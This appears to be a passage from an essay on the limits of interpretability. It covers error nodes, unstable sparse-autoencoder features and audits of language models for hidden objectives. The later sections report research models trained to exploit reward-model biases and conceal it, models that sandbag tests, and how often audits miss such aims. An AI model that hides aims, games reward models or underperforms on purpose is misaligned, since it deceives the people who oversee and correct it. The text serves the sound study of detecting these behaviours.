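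The researchers therefore add a correction for each prompt. Suppose a layer outputs 10 and the features account for 7. They add an *error node* that supplies the missing 3. On another prompt the features might account for 11, and the error node would supply −1. The corrected version gives exactly the same answer as the original model, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique, points out that this holds only for the prompt the correction was computed for. The match is not evidence that the features are right, because any features would give the same answer once the error nodes had made up the difference.

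In a graph, an error node influences other nodes but nothing influences it. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". Someone tracing an answer back to the prompt has to stop when she reaches one.

One measure of how often error nodes interrupt the path from prompt to answer is the share of the prompt's influence that passes only through features. For the small model it was 61%, so error nodes interrupted the other 39%. A more lenient measure, the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features, was 80%. The first figure is lower because interruptions accumulate along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence gets through two steps without meeting an error node, but only 41% gets through four.

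Some cases are much worse than these averages. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a program to search for passwords, and scrambled the capitalization and spelling to disguise the request. The model refused. The researchers wanted to know what had caused the refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They think this is because the prompt was so unlike the text they had used to train the transcoder. This is a problem for safety, because people who want a model to misbehave often use strange prompts.

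Error nodes mark places where an attribution graph is missing something, but the graphs also have unmarked gaps. A mechanism called *attention* determines which earlier words a language model takes information from, and the method treats the results as given. When Ameisen and his colleagues asked a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer mainly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, and it would not have done so even with no error nodes.

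Even a transcoder that made no errors on its training text might compute its results differently from the original model and make errors on other text. This is a practical version of the problem that Moore proved exists for machines observed only from outside. Unlike Moore's experimenter, the researchers can change a feature inside the model and check whether the effects match the graph. They found reasonable agreement one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

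Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations, then draws attribution graphs from the pieces. The paper calls its own explanations incomplete because nobody could calculate the model's answer from such a graph alone. An Alignment Forum post, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, argues that recent autoencoder designs have made features easier to interpret but have not improved our understanding of the error, which may be irreducible. That is slightly too pessimistic. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10% of one autoencoder's error from features in earlier parts of the model, so researchers can trace at least a little of it to a source.

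### Whether the features are the model's parts

Even if an autoencoder left no error, its features might still not be the model's real parts. In the example above, A at strength 2 and B at strength 4 reproduce (2, 4) exactly, and so do C at strength 3⅓ and B at strength 1⅓. Both descriptions use two active features, so neither the error nor the number of active features favors either one.

Looking at many activations does not always reveal which features they are made of. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along a single direction and differ only in strength. Suppose they are all multiples of (1, 0), such as (6, 0). An autoencoder with features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can reproduce (6, 0) by giving both a strength of 5, because the second entries cancel. Features (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) would also work, at strength 3.75.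 There are infinitely many such pairs, and none includes (1, 0), the only direction in the activations.

A researcher who tests these features by removing one could be misled. Without the second feature of the first pair, the reconstruction is (3, 4). The second entry was always zero in the original activations, so any effect the 4 has on the model's answer comes from the particular features the autoencoder learned.

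Researchers cannot normally check an autoencoder's features against the true ones, because nobody knows what the true ones are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used synthetic data so that they would know the true features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 of them at a time, with some directions appearing far more often than others. They trained autoencoders with 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at once, to match the data.

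All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. They found mainly the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones. When every direction was equally common, one design still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered just 3 of the 3,200 directions, while another recovered 99.9%. Real features are probably related to one another in ways that random directions are not, so these percentages may not apply to language models. Still, the results show that an autoencoder can reconstruct most of the activity while recovering almost none of the true directions.

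Korznikov and his colleagues also tested autoencoders on real activations from Gemma 2. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at random values or kept close to them. On a test of how well a written description predicts when a feature is active, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of using features to change particular facts in the model's answers, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

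This weakens the usual evidence that features are real, since a feature with a random direction can apparently have a convincing label. It does not show that training achieves nothing. As Shi and colleagues point out, the comparison versions still learned everything that was not fixed, and another test that requires changing a model's behaviour with only a few features did distinguish trained directions from random ones.

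### Different sizes and different seeds

Two autoencoders trained on the same model often find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. Some of the added features reduced the smaller one's error, so it must have been missing information. Others increased the error because they repeated information it already had in another form.

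However, a larger autoencoder may replace a smaller one's features rather than add to them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and describe the same square with one. Training favours using fewer active features, so the larger autoencoder may learn the nine combinations even if the model keeps colour and shape separate.

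To look for such combinations, Leask and his colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They concluded that small autoencoders leave things out and that large ones contain features that are not basic units. They were unsure whether basic units exist, and recommended choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task.

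Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Training starts from random values set by a number called the *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two smaller ones trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%.

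They then trained nine autoencoders on Pythia. On average, about 35% of each autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight, and many of these had clear explanations. The percentage fell slowly with each extra autoencoder, and the curve that fitted best levelled off above zero. If that curve is right, a researcher who keeps training autoencoders will keep finding new features, whereas the naturalist could expect to run out of new moths eventually because the wood has a fixed number of species. The researcher can't tell whether she is discovering more of the model or just more ways to divide it up.

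Later work suggests that much of it is the second. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but it comes from a different model, smaller autoencoders and a looser definition of a match. Most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never.

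Taken together, the features that almost never reappeared covered much the same region of the activations in every autoencoder, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two people could describe positions in the same field with no direction in common, if one used distances north and east and the other used distances north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and his colleagues also found that removing these unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more.

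A claim to have listed all of a model's features does not yet have a definite meaning, because the list changes with the size and random seed of the autoencoder used to find them. A surveyor can ask whether she has listed every room in a house because she decided beforehand what counts as a room. The parts of a house can also be listed correctly in more than one way, such as by room or by trade, but builders have good reasons for both lists, whereas nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

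Researchers can make more modest claims without a complete list of features. They can say that certain features appear regardless of the seed, or that the unstable ones cover a particular region of the activations. They can also test whether the model has information about a specific concept, but only if they have thought of that concept in advance.

### Looking for a hidden aim

A model could have a secret aim even if none of the features in an autoencoder trained on it has a label like "deceive the user". The aim might be in the reconstruction error, or spread over several features with innocent labels. The autoencoder is particularly likely to miss an aim that affects the model only in rare situations, since the autoencoders in Korznikov and his colleagues' experiment mostly found common features. Unstable features have low average importance, but a feature that is unimportant on average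 can still determine what the model does in a rare situation.

Researchers can test how well such searches work by deliberately hiding an aim in a model. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a program that scores their answers. The team wrote fictional documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and trained a language model on these documents. Then they trained it to exploit many of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It also learned to exploit some of the others, so it seemed to have acquired the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

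Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim within the three days allowed. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attempts to get the model to reveal its aim. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

This is good evidence that an audit can find a hidden aim and that access to the weights and data helps a great deal, but weak evidence about what a failed search means. Even three independent successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that fails 63% of the time, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. These successes were not independent in the relevant sense, since all three teams examined the same model. The training data also contained documents describing the biases the model exploited, and the teams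 knew they were in an exercise, so they had reason to keep looking.

Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described tests of an automated investigator on the same model. A single investigation found the aim 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many raised this to 42%. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and her method finds such aims 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 6%.

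*AuditBench* (2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties. Automated investigators had more success with models that had learned their behaviour from fictional documents than from examples. Marks and his colleagues had used such documents, so their model's hidden behaviour may have been easier than average to find.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the hidden behaviour was *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, some that sandbagged and others that were simply less capable, and another team could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

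These exercises include only aims that the organisers thought of and managed to train into a model. They can show that a method misses some hidden aims, but not how many it would miss among aims that arose by accident in ordinary training. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some hidden behaviour may be undetectable by any efficient test.

### How developers word their claims

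Anthropic now publishes reports on the risk that a model might sabotage the work people give it. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company called this risk "very low but not negligible". It had used almost the same words in an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic argues that the model is unlikely to have a dangerous and consistent hidden aim, given what its tests and audits have found, but it does not claim that the model has no hidden aim. It also argues that a model with such an aim would have trouble concealing it, and that monitoring would limit the damage. Monitoring would offer some protection even if the audits had missed an aim, much as a bank limits what each clerk can withdraw without having to prove that every clerk is honest.

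The wording suits the evidence better than a flat denial would. But "very low" is a judgement that the published detection rates do not determine. The auditor with a 42% success rate ended at 6% only because she started at 10%. If she had started at 1%, the same search would have brought her to about 0.6%, and she could not have determined which starting point was right from anything she found inside the model.
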